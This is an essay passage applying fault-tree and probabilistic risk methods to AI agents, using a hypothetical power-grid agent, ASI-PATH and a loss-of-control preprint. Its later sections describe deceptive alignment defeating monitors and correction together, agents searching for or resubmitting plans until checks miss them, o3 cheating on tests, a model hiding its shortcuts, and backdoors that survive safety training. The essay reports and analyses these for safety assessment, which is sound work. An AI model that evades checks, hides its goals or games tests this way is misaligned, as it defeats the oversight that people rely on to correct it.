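*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides a cleaner demonstration. Agents in groups of nine each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers put a number in each agent's prompt, using the same number for all nine members of a group in one condition and different numbers in the other. The full set of prompts was identical in both conditions, and only the grouping changed. With a model called Sol, the agents chose the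 most popular option almost equally often, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones. Yet no group with a shared number completed all eight jobs, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did. Statistics on individual agents would not have revealed this difference, because it came from how the agents were grouped.

### The defective component objection

A fault-tree analyst may find this too subtle. On this view, an AI system that doesn't do what its designers wanted is defective, and engineers have long known how to deal with defective parts.

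Some misaligned systems have clearly failed. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model acts on its own motive against its user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. Such a model breaks a written requirement, so an analyst can record a failure without debating definitions. The same is true of the coin agent.

The objection is also correct that the grid agent failed relative to its designers' intention, since they did not want a blackout. But nobody can test a system against an intention the way they can test it against a written requirement. An inspector can compare a pump with its specification before the storm, and a second inspector will get the same answer. To compare the grid agent with what its designers wanted, the inspector would have to ask them about situations they may never have considered. Even asking doesn't always settle the matter.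 The instructions for the sepsis program contained two incompatible demands, so whether a program that catches 80% of cases for $1,300 per patient is a success depends on which demand mattered more.

Testers can still recover part of an intention. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating matched what the user wanted, the model answered no ten times out of ten. They can also keep some tests hidden or have people read a sample of the work. But each check covers only the situations that someone thought to include. If the designers build a check into training, it becomes part of the coded reward, and the system can learn to satisfy the check instead of the intention behind it. The model in Google's run, for example, learned not to mention its shortcuts.

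Calling the agent "defective" can also lead people to look for the problem in the wrong place. An engineer can take apart a broken pump and find how it differs from others of its model, but the grid agent is the same as every other copy, and it is the score that needs repair. If the utility had written down the old dispatchers' limit on imports, the agent would have exceeded it on the first day it ran the lines nearly full, and anyone reading the meters could have called that a failure.

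## Writing a wrong goal into the tree

To include the grid agent's score in a fault tree, an analyst could write "the agent's goal is misspecified" as a basic event at the bottom. The notation allows this because a basic event can be any fault. But the reader may learn very little from that box, and a probability beside it may mislead them.

### Four tests for a basic event

Vesely and colleagues don't give a checklist for basic events, but their rules for drawing trees imply one:

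1. The event is a clearly defined state, and its description includes the circumstances that make it a fault.
2. The event needs no further analysis for the decision at hand.
3. Its probability, if it has one, has a stated basis.
4. The tree shows how the event affects the probabilities of other events.

"The agent's goal is misspecified" fails the first test because every written objective leaves something out. Read literally, the event is nearly certain for any agent, harmless or not. The grid agent's score also ignores the price of imported power, for example, and that omission has never caused an outage. "The score leaves out region-wide blackouts, and the agent controls imports" is much better because anyone who can open the scoring software can check it.

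The second test applies to the steps above the event as well as those below it. Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to look only for the immediate causes of each event, a habit they call the "Think Small" rule, because an analyst who skips a step may miss a fault. A score doesn't black out a region by itself. The agent has to find that importing more power raises its score, nobody can have capped the imports, and demand has to jump at a bad moment:

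```
The region loses power                              [AND]
 |
 +-- Imports are too high for two lines to carry    [AND]
 |     +-- A: the score leaves out region-wide
 |     |      blackouts
 |     +-- B: no rule caps total imports
 |     +-- C: the agent finds that importing more
 |            raises its score
 |
 +-- D: demand jumps between two instructions and
 |      overloads a line
 |
 +-- E: the local stations cannot supply the region
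        alone
```

The relays do not appear in the tree because, under the "No Miracles" rule, the analyst assumes that they trip as designed. The analyst could extend the tree below A by asking why the utility kept emergencies in a separate register. That would help someone writing rules for future scores, but someone deciding whether to switch this agent on can stop at A.

For the third test, the utility needs no statistics to give A, B and E a probability of 1 each, because it can confirm all three by looking up the score, the agent's specification and the capacity of its own power stations. Assigning a probability would be harder if the agent had learned a wrong goal from mild summers, because nobody could look that up. The probability would rest on somebody's judgement, and the analyst should record whose judgement it was and what it was based on.

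The fourth test is the easiest to fail without noticing. With A, B and E certain, and C very likely if the agent is competent, the probability of this blackout is roughly that of D. An analyst might estimate D from the records of the human dispatchers, who kept imports below 2,000 megawatts, or 667 per line. At those levels, demand had to jump by at least 1,000 megawatts to bring the lines to their limits. With the agent running each line at 950 megawatts, a jump of 150 is enough. The old records describe demand correctly, but they give the wrong probability for an overload. As with the clogged pumps, the analyst needs the probability of "D, given A, B and C".

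### Choosing a symbol

Vesely and colleagues provide four symbols that could hold the agent's goal. An analyst who chooses one of them also makes a claim about the goal:

| Symbol | Meaning in the handbook | Claim about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (basic event) | A fault that starts a sequence and needs no further development | The wrong goal is a fault, and the analysis has gone far enough |
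| Diamond (undeveloped event) | An event left undeveloped because it matters little or because information is lacking | Nobody knows enough about the goal to analyse it |
| House (external event) | An event that normally occurs and is not itself a fault | The goal is an ordinary feature of the system |
| Ellipse (conditioning event) beside an INHIBIT gate | A condition that must hold before one event can cause another | The goal is a standing condition that makes some other event dangerous |

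An INHIBIT gate is a special case of an AND gate, so using one instead of an ordinary AND gate doesn't change the minimal cut sets or the arithmetic. But it does affect what readers think is wrong and what they try to fix.

The house symbol fits the event's likelihood, since the omission from the score is there every day. But it would group the score, which the utility wrote and can change, with hot weather, which the utility can only plan for. The diamond suits a learned goal that nobody can inspect. Because the diamond is used both for events that matter little and for events that nobody understands, the analyst should write the reason beside it.

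The circle is acceptable if the description is as specific as event A's. The wrong goal can be said to "occur" even though the omission had been in place for months before the hot afternoon. Vesely and colleagues distinguish between a fault occurring and a fault existing, and advise analysts to draw the tree as if nothing could be repaired, so that a fault continues to exist after it occurs. On this reading, the wrong goal occurred when somebody wrote the score.

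The INHIBIT gate fits the blackout best. In one of the handbook's examples, cold weather freezes a fuel line only if the temperature falls below the freezing point of petrol. In the grid, the event is a jump in demand, which leads to a blackout only on the condition that the agent has already loaded the lines beyond what two of them can carry. The analyst can develop that condition separately, down to the score and the missing cap.

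In another version of the gate, the ellipse contains a proportion, for cases in which the input causes the output only some of the time. An analyst might write that 2% of hot afternoons lead to a blackout when this agent is in charge. That is reasonable if somebody has measured the proportion for this agent, either on real afternoons or in simulation.

### The ASI-PATH model

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried something similar on a far larger scale. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model, ASI-PATH, concerns a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it is superintelligent and gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.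 Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe:

1. Superintelligence can arise in this way.
2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so that the AI gains its advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Of the six conditions in the tree's third layer, the first three concern the AI's power and the last three concern its goals, including whether anything stops the AI from acting on them.

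Barrett and Baum develop the fourth condition much further. They distinguish three approaches to making goals safe: mathematical proof before launch, training during the AI's self-improvement, and anything else. Each approach can go wrong in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory fails, the implementation fails, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these can happen before or during the self-improvement, so there are 30 entries at the bottom of this branch.

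Goal misspecification belongs under "theory failure". An example is a chess-playing AI that causes a catastrophe by relentlessly trying to play better. Coding errors and hardware glitches belong under "implementation failure". The distinction is useful because ordinary software testing might catch a coding error but would do little about a badly chosen goal.

The model also handles dependence fairly well. It combines the fault tree with an influence diagram, in which arrows run from decisions to the events they affect. For instance, a decision to encourage safety research has an arrow to each of the 30 entries, so an analyst can see that all of them would probably become more likely if that research stopped.

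Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities, because many of the quantities were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have taken much more research. They were also unsure about some of the gates, and labelled one "AND/OR?". Its branch lists four kinds of protection that designers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during self-improvement, and other measures. If any one of these is sufficient, a failure requires all four to go wrong, and the gate is an AND. If all four are necessary, a failure requires only one to go wrong, and the gate is an OR.

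Suppose each of the four protections has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. Under an AND gate, the branch fails with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Under an OR gate, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. These results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and better estimates for the individual protections would not settle which gate is right. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates its own probability. They leave estimating the numbers to later work but think people should attempt this, carefully.

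### Events that repeat the top event

ASI-PATH does worst on the first test. Its glossary defines goal safety as measures that give the AI goals under which it does not use its advantage to cause a major global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, likewise call an AI's goals unsafe if pursuing them would cause catastrophe. Once the AI has the power to act and nothing deters it, "the goals are unsafe" means much the same as "there will be a catastrophe".

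The other conditions in ASI-PATH keep it from being entirely circular, but a cruder tree would be. Suppose an analyst of the grid writes "the region loses power" at the top, puts an OR gate under it, and enters "the agent has an unsafe goal" as one of the causes. If "unsafe" means "such that the region loses power", that event is a minimal cut set with a single member. It looks like an important finding because analysts examine such sets first. But if a panel of experts puts the event at 5%, its contribution to the top event is also 5%, and the tree has added nothing to the estimate, because the experts already had to judge the chance of a blackout to give that figure.

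Some repetition is legitimate, since every input to an OR gate restates the output with a cause. "The valve is closed because of a human error" is acceptable because an investigator can look for the error. An event that describes a wrong goal is acceptable if someone could establish that it holds without waiting for the top event. People can check before the summer whether a score omits blackouts, but an analyst who calls a goal "unsafe" has to describe what makes it unsafe before anyone can check.

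### Known errors and unknown errors

Even if the analyst has defined the event properly, Leveson would still object to assigning it a probability. In *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, she describes an explosion in a US Air Force system that had two relief valves to prevent excess pressure. An operator opened the primary valve by command and was supposed to open the backup if the primary failed. One day the operator gave the command, and two indicator lights showed that the valve had opened, but it was still closed. The operator saw no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded.

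The designers had wired the lights to indicate power at the valve, not the valve's position. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but it had overlooked the wiring. The same type of mistake contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where an indicator showed that a valve had been ordered to close, but the valve was stuck open.

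Suppose, for illustration, that each valve sticks once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other. Both will then stick once in a million demands. But an operator who trusts the lights never tries the backup, so excess pressure goes unrelieved whenever the primary valve sticks, which is once in 1,000 demands. An assessment with this omission would understate the rate of unrelieved pressure by a factor of 1,000, even if its figure for each valve were exact.

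Leveson argues that nobody could have quantified the probability of the wiring error, and that anyone who had identified it should have removed it instead of assigning it a probability. This is plainly right for known errors. If a utility reads its agent's score and finds that blackouts don't count, the omission is certain, and the utility should correct the score or cap the imports instead of entering the omission in the tree at 30%.

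The argument is weaker for errors that nobody has found. After correcting the score, the utility still can't be sure that the score has no other dangerous omission, and it has to decide whether to switch the agent on. Leaving that possibility out of the tree gives it a probability of zero in the total, which is the mistake the Air Force's analysts made. Leveson replies that analysts who have no figure for such causes often make one up. The Management Oversight Risk Tree, an earlier attempt to include management errors in fault trees, became a general checklist with hundreds of questions.

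### How safety standards treat design errors

Engineers who certify electronic safety equipment have mostly avoided such figures. Their main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes its 2010 edition's definitions, which divide the failures of a safety-related system into two kinds.

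A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, or in Ladkin's paraphrase, "your kit breaks". Such failures occur at unpredictable times but at fairly predictable rates. Every other failure is systematic, meaning that it follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. The standard treats the rates of systematic failures as impossible to quantify accurately, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

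The grid agent closely fits the description of a systematic failure. Replacing it with a fresh copy would not help, and engineers could reproduce the blackout by simulating the hot afternoon. IEC 61508 lists human error in the safety requirements among the causes of systematic failure, so it uses "failure" more broadly than Leveson does. An engineer who follows the standard could call the blackout a systematic failure, while Leveson would say that no component failed.

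The standard relies on good process to control these failures. IEC (2010) has one annex of techniques for controlling random hardware failures and another for avoiding systematic failures. SILMETRIC (2014), a functional safety consultancy, explained in a talk that parts also need a "systematic capability" that suits the required level of safety. An assessor therefore examines how a company specified, designed and tested its software, rather than estimating an hourly failure rate for the design.

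The right process for a trained system is less clear. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the definitions for the third edition, includes new terms for software technologies such as AI. But definitions are not a method for checking a learned goal. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical systems.

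### The probability of perfection

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, two specialists in software reliability, proposed a way to quantify a possible design error without assigning it a failure rate. The idea came from assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which could shut the reactor down. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have had no design faults.

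Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. The probability of perfection is an assessor's degree of belief that the system is perfect. They prefer "perfect" to "correct" because people judge correctness against detailed requirements, which may be wrong. A program that scores the grid agent exactly as specified is correct even if its scores lead the dispatch system to black out the region, but that dispatch system is not perfect. Perfection therefore covers goal misspecification, provided that the assessor has properly identified the losses to avoid.

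For a system like the one at Sizewell B, they derive an upper limit on the probability of failure on demand:

P(both channels fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, P_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, and C is the probability of a mistake that affects both, such as a wrong idea of what the system must do. They suggest plausible values of 1 in 1,000 for P_A, 1 in 100 for P_B and 1 in 100,000 for C:

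0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002

That is one failure in 50,000 demands, and half of it comes from C.

P_A can be multiplied by P_B, even though two programs written for the same job tend to fail on the same difficult cases, because P_B is the probability that the simple channel's design has a flaw anywhere, not that it fails on a particular demand. If the assessor knows both probabilities, learning that the simple channel has a flaw gives no information about whether the complex one will fail on this demand. Littlewood and Rushby also assume, pessimistically, that a flawed simple channel fails whenever the complex channel does.

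The term C matters because a misunderstanding can defeat both channels. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because they ran out of fuel, although there was plenty in its other tanks. The aircraft had two computers to control the fuel pumps, and the "healthiest" was in charge. That computer computed the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. A flawed idea of what counted as a healthy computer disabled both the pumping and the alarm.

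In the grid, the agent would be the complex channel. No assessor could credibly claim that it was perfect, since the method requires extreme simplicity and extensive analysis for that claim. But the utility could add a small device that prevents total imports from exceeding 2,000 megawatts, and an assessor might well be 99% confident that the device was perfect. That confidence would mean little if the people who forgot the margin also set the limit, because their mistake would then belong in C. An agent that searches for ways around the device would also weaken the assumption that the two channels have nothing else in common.

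Littlewood and Rushby chose a cautious value of P_B because, as they admit, nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities. Later work has tried to give the figure a firmer basis. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* uses the record of earlier, similar systems. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* addresses a remaining difficulty, that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are not independent. An assessor who sees one channel do badly in tests may doubt the other, for instance because the same company specified both.

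### A fixed condition and a failure rate

For a single system, the arithmetic is simpler. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of failure on a random demand as

P(failure) = P(faulty) × P(failure, if faulty)

Suppose the utility has corrected the known omission in its agent's score. An assessor puts the chance of another dangerous omission at 10% and estimates that an agent with such an omission would black out the region on 2% of hot afternoons. The probability of a blackout on the next hot afternoon is then 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

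So far, it makes no difference whether the 10% is a belief about a fixed condition or part of a failure rate. It makes a large difference over time. If the goal is wrong, it is wrong on every afternoon, and if it is right, no number of afternoons will make it wrong. The probability of at least one blackout in n afternoons is therefore 0.1 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ), which can never exceed 10%. An analyst who enters 0.002 as a failure rate would calculate 1 − 0.998ⁿ instead:

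| Hot afternoons | Chance of a blackout, fixed condition | Chance of a blackout, failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 86% |

The two views also differ in how the assessor should update on experience. After 100 hot afternoons without a blackout, the assessor should lower the probability of a wrong goal from 10% to about 1.5%, because an agent with a wrong goal would probably have caused a blackout by then. If the failure rate were instead known to be 0.2%, those afternoons would not change the estimate. The assessor may count only afternoons that test the goal, and only if nobody has changed the agent or the grid in the meantime. A hundred mild afternoons would be almost no evidence. The calculation also assumes that an agent with a wrong goal has a constant 2% chance of causing a blackout each hot afternoon, but that chance may rise if the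 agent keeps finding better plans.

Rushby and colleagues apply the same reasoning to aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had completed over 62 million flights by 2014, but tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. They suggest that regulators at first need to be confident only about the first six months of a small fleet, rather than the aircraft's whole lifetime. That fleet's record then supports the next six months of a larger one. A utility could likewise begin with one district for one summer.

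The initial 10% still needs a basis, and Rushby and colleagues argue that good development practice supplies one. Under DO-178C, a guideline for aircraft software, developers must meet 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for a much less critical class. The additional work is meant to make people more confident that the software has no faults, and that confidence can be expressed as a probability. To estimate it, Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met certain objectives would ever fail because of flawed requirements. The grid's assessor could similarly ask people who write scores how many of 100 scores, drafted and reviewed as carefully as this one, would leave out something that could black out a region.

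This brings the practice under IEC 61508 closer to Littlewood and Rushby's than it first appears. Both rely on the quality of the process, but they differ over whether to express the resulting confidence as a number. Barrett and Baum use the same kind of number in their companion chapter when they assign a probability to superintelligence being possible, a question with a definite but unknown answer.

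They also warn about uniform distributions, which treat all possibilities as equally likely. These can represent ignorance, but the result depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. An assessor who knows nothing about a goal might give "right" and "wrong" 50% each. Another who knows just as little might list one right goal and three kinds of wrong goal, give each 25%, and arrive at 75% for "wrong".

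A probability for a wrong goal is therefore defensible if the analyst presents it as uncertainty about a fixed condition and explains where it came from. Presenting it as a failure rate is misleading, because that implies that the goal goes wrong from time to time, like a pump, and that spares would help. Vesely and colleagues observe that tossing a coin with two tails is not a random experiment. A person who hasn't examined the coin may reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it has two tails, but this doesn't mean it has two tails on one toss in ten.

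The error is greatest when there are several copies. If ten regions install the same agent with the same score, there is a 10% chance that all ten have the wrong goal. An analyst who treated the goals as ten independent faults would put that chance at one in ten billion.

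## Calculating risk when the AI system selects its actions

An analyst has to estimate both the probability that the AI system has a wrong goal and the probability that the safeguards around it fail, then combine the figures, usually by multiplying them. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint posted in June 2026, does this for advanced AI in general. It estimates a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of such systems by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

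That interval is very narrow for such a question. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and estimates depend on who is asked. The preprint itself cites an expert survey in which estimates for losing control of superintelligent systems ranged from 10% to 80%.

### Six threats and their safeguards

The preprint uses a bow-tie diagram, which has a fault tree on the left, the top event in the middle and an event tree on the right. An event tree works forwards, from an event to its possible consequences. On the left are six threats, each with two or three safeguards that might stop it. The preprint multiplies the starting probability of each threat by the failure probabilities of its safeguards:

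| Threat | Starting probability | Failure probabilities of safeguards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.45 | 0.0162 |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.5, 0.55, 0.4 | 0.0198 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.0270 |
| Loss of openness to correction | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.0148 |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.0218 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.0248 |

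Deceptive alignment means that an AI system behaves well while people are checking it so that it can pursue a different goal later. The three safeguards against it are training the system to accept correction, monitoring it and inspecting its internals, and using alignment techniques meant to keep working as systems become more capable.

The six products add up to about 12.4%. The preprint then replaces each input with a range, such as 50–70% instead of 60%, and repeats the calculation 1,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. The median result is a little higher than 12.4% because several of the ranges extend further above the original input than below it.

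The right side of the bow-tie produces a severity score of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10. The preprint presents this as the severity to expect once control has been lost, but its formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the low score is not evidence that losing control would be mild. Without the 12.8% factor, the most likely values add up to about 14, which is above the scale's maximum.

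### Why the interval is so narrow

If one accepts that such inputs can have probabilities, as degrees of belief, the interval shows how much the result varies when the 23 inputs on the left vary independently. In a typical run some inputs are high and others low, so their errors largely cancel. The same formula gives about 4% if every input is at the low end of its range and about 30% if every input is at the high end, but the simulation almost never comes near either figure.

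Real errors may well be in the same direction, since the inputs come from a small body of overlapping literature. For instance, alignment techniques are a safeguard against three of the threats and are entered as three separate inputs with the same range. If experts overrate these techniques, all three inputs will be too optimistic. The preprint's sensitivity test illustrates the effect by moving just the six starting probabilities together to one end of their ranges or the other. This changed the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval.

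The ranges are also judgements. One safeguard is containment, which means running an AI system in an isolated environment. The preprint bases containment's failure probability of 50–70% partly on accounts of a role-playing game in which a person playing the AI tried to talk a human guard into letting it out. For many other safeguards, according to the preprint's notes, no source gives the figure directly. More simulation runs would estimate the median more precisely, but they would not provide more evidence for these inputs.

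### Safeguards that fail together

The preprint assumes that safeguards fail independently and acknowledges that this may understate the risk. The understatement can be large. Suppose deceptive alignment has a starting probability of 0.15 and three safeguards each fail half the time, all within the preprint's ranges. If the safeguards are independent, the threat gets past all three with probability 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.019.

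But a system that hides its goal might defeat all three safeguards. It could appear to accept correction during training, give the monitors nothing suspicious to find, and seem to respond to the alignment techniques. If one hidden goal defeats all three half the time, the probability is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, four times as high as if the safeguards failed independently. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, because each still fails half the time.

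An analyst can show this in a fault tree in the same way as for the clogged pumps, by entering for each safeguard the probability that it fails given that the previous ones have:

| Dependence between the safeguards | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.019 |
| The others usually fail if the first does | 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| All three fail together | 0.15 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 | 0.075 |

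Fault tree notation can represent dependence between safeguards, but the analyst has to know that the dependence exists and roughly how strong it is. By Vesely and colleagues' rules, adding the probabilities of the preprint's threats can only overstate the total, but multiplying the failure probabilities of its safeguards as if they were independent can greatly understate it. If the safeguards against each threat were as dependent as possible, the preprint's most likely values would give a total of about 38% instead of 12.4%.

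Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might cause them to fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though the overlap varies considerably. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often techniques fail together.

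In one relevant experiment, researchers deliberately gave a model a "backdoor", a bad behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The backdoor remained after training on human feedback, on examples of good behaviour and on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, even in combination. Such experiments could supply the conditional probabilities an analyst needs, since they show how often a second safeguard works on a system that has already defeated the first. However, the planted behaviour may differ from a goal that a system learns by itself.

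Dependence between safeguards also affects which one is worth adding. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A second safeguard that also fails 10% of the time, but always in the same cases, adds nothing. If the second safeguard instead failed 30% of the time, independently of the first, both would fail only 3% of the time.

### Searching for a plan that passes

Conditional probabilities for a typical plan can mislead even when they are correct, because an optimizer does not pick a typical plan. Suppose the utility in the grid example puts three automatic checks between the agent and the power lines. Each check misses 10% of dangerous plans, and a dangerous plan that gets past one check is no more likely than any other dangerous plan to get past the next. A dangerous plan picked at random passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

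That looks reassuring until one asks how many dangerous plans there are. Among 10,000 of them, about ten will pass, and the agent needs only one:

| Dangerous plans | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A fourth independent check with the same miss rate would reduce the expected number of passing plans by a factor of ten, but the number would return to its previous level if the agent could search ten times as many plans. Additional checks still help, provided that the utility compares their combined miss rate with the size of the search. The calculation assumes that the plans are substantially different. If the 10,000 plans are minor variations on one idea, the checks will probably treat them much alike, and the effective number of plans is far smaller.

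The agent can choose a dangerous plan without trying to outwit anyone. Suppose 90,000 safe plans also pass. If the agent picked a passing plan at random, it would pick a dangerous one about once in 9,000 choices. But the agent picks the plan with the best score, and in this example heavy imports prevent the small outages that count against a plan. If the ten dangerous plans that pass also have the best scores, a complete search will end with one of them.

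An analyst can redraw the tree to ask about the plan instead of the individual checks:

```
A dangerous plan reaches the power lines         [AND]
 |
 +-- A: at least one dangerous plan would pass
 |      all three checks
 |
 +-- B: such a plan scores better than any
 |      safe plan, given A
 |
 +-- C: the agent finds such a plan,
 |      given A and B
 |
 +-- D: nobody stops the agent before it can
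        submit the plan, given A, B and C
```

Multiplying the three miss rates in the old tree gave 0.001. In the new tree, A is almost certain if there are 10,000 different dangerous plans, so the risk depends mainly on B, C and D. The fault tree can include all four events, but the method does not supply their probabilities. An analyst has to estimate them by studying the score, the range of possible plans and how the agent searches.

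### Limits on the search

Event B depends on the goal. If a change to the score made heavy imports unattractive, the agent would have no reason to choose a dangerous plan, even if many such plans would pass. A more powerful search would then help it find good safe plans.

The agent's chance of finding a passing plan (event C) depends on how well it can predict the checks. If its predictions are accurate, it can discard thousands of plans internally and submit only one that will pass. Access to the checks can make a large difference, as METR suspected it did when o3 cheated.

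An agent that knows nothing about the checks has to try plans on the real system. If it submits dangerous plans at random, it will need an average of 1,000 submissions to get one through, and the utility will see the 999 that were blocked. If the utility suspends the agent after the first blocked plan, the chance of a dangerous plan getting through is 1 in 1,000. If the utility waits for ten blocked plans, the chance is about 1%. Limiting the number of tries works well as long as the agent cannot test its plans elsewhere first.

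The reason a check misses dangerous plans also matters, because an agent can exploit two checks with the same 10% miss rate in different ways. A simulator that leaves out a certain relay will miss the same plans every time, so an agent that finds one can reuse it. A human reviewer who is distracted one time in ten will miss different plans on different days. The agent cannot find these lapses by studying the plans, though it could resubmit a rejected plan until a lapse lets it through.

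Some safeguards hold no matter how many plans the agent compares. If the device that limits total imports to 2,000 megawatts works, every plan to exceed that limit fails. The remaining risk depends on whether the limit prevents every route to a blackout and whether the agent can affect the device.

### Terrorists in an event tree

Risk analysts have had a similar dispute about human attackers. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the risk that terrorists would use them. Its event tree traced an attack from a group's decision to act, through its choice of target and agent, to the casualties. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices much as they would for an earthquake or a reactor fault.

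DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In a 2008 report, the Council's committee said that representing terrorists' decisions only as random variables was a fundamental problem. It argued that, for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary will take a course of action should be an output of the analysis rather than an input. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can observe a country's defences and adjust their plans. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected this and several other faults.

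To illustrate the problem, five members of the committee imagined experts assessing the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*). The experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center being the target and another to aircraft being the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

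An event tree averages over its branches, while an attacker selects one. Dividing a risk among many branches does not reduce the total, but averaging over them can understate the risk when the attacker chooses the worst. Suppose a group could attack any of 100 targets, and an attack would kill 3,000 people at one of them and 10 at each of the others. The expected number of deaths per attack is about 40 if all targets are equally likely, but 3,000 if the group picks the worst one.

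A chapter of the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommends supplementing event trees with other models, including decision trees and games in which the attacker chooses. Event trees can still represent chance events and combine expert opinion with equations and simulations.

### The defence of expert probabilities

DHS (2008) replied that its probabilities already reflected an intelligent adversary, because the intelligence analysts who provided them had first discussed terrorists' objectives and how terrorists make decisions. One member of the committee had argued at a meeting that this was possible. DHS also reported that a separate, simpler decision analysis had confirmed 75–80% of its rankings.

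In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the approach. They argued that all probabilities depend on the assessor's current knowledge, for terrorists as much as for natural hazards or machines. Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, and two of its critics on the committee, Gregory Parnell and Gerald Brown, had worked on the models proposed as alternatives.

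The argument about knowledge is sound as far as it goes. An expert can assign a probability to an opponent's choice, as people do when they bet on chess. But Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that the attacker will act on what the attacker knows, which may be more than the defender knows. They give an example with two possible attacks:

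- Attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance.
- Either would cost a million lives if it succeeded against an undefended target.
- The defender can protect strongly against one attack, saving 900,000 of those lives, or moderately against both, saving 800,000 whichever occurs.

If the attacker knows only these odds, B is the obvious choice, and the defender should protect against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which has a 30% chance of success. The defender's two best options then save, on average:

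| Defence | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protection against B | 0.6 × 900,000 | 540,000 |
| Moderate protection against both | 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 | 576,000 |

The research raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72% and changes the best defence, even though the defender's original estimates of 30% and 60% were correct. If the attacker could research both options and acted only when one would work, the chance of success would still be 72%, but there would be no failed attacks. A record without failed attacks would therefore be poor evidence of safety, and the same applies to an AI system that can predict which plans will pass.

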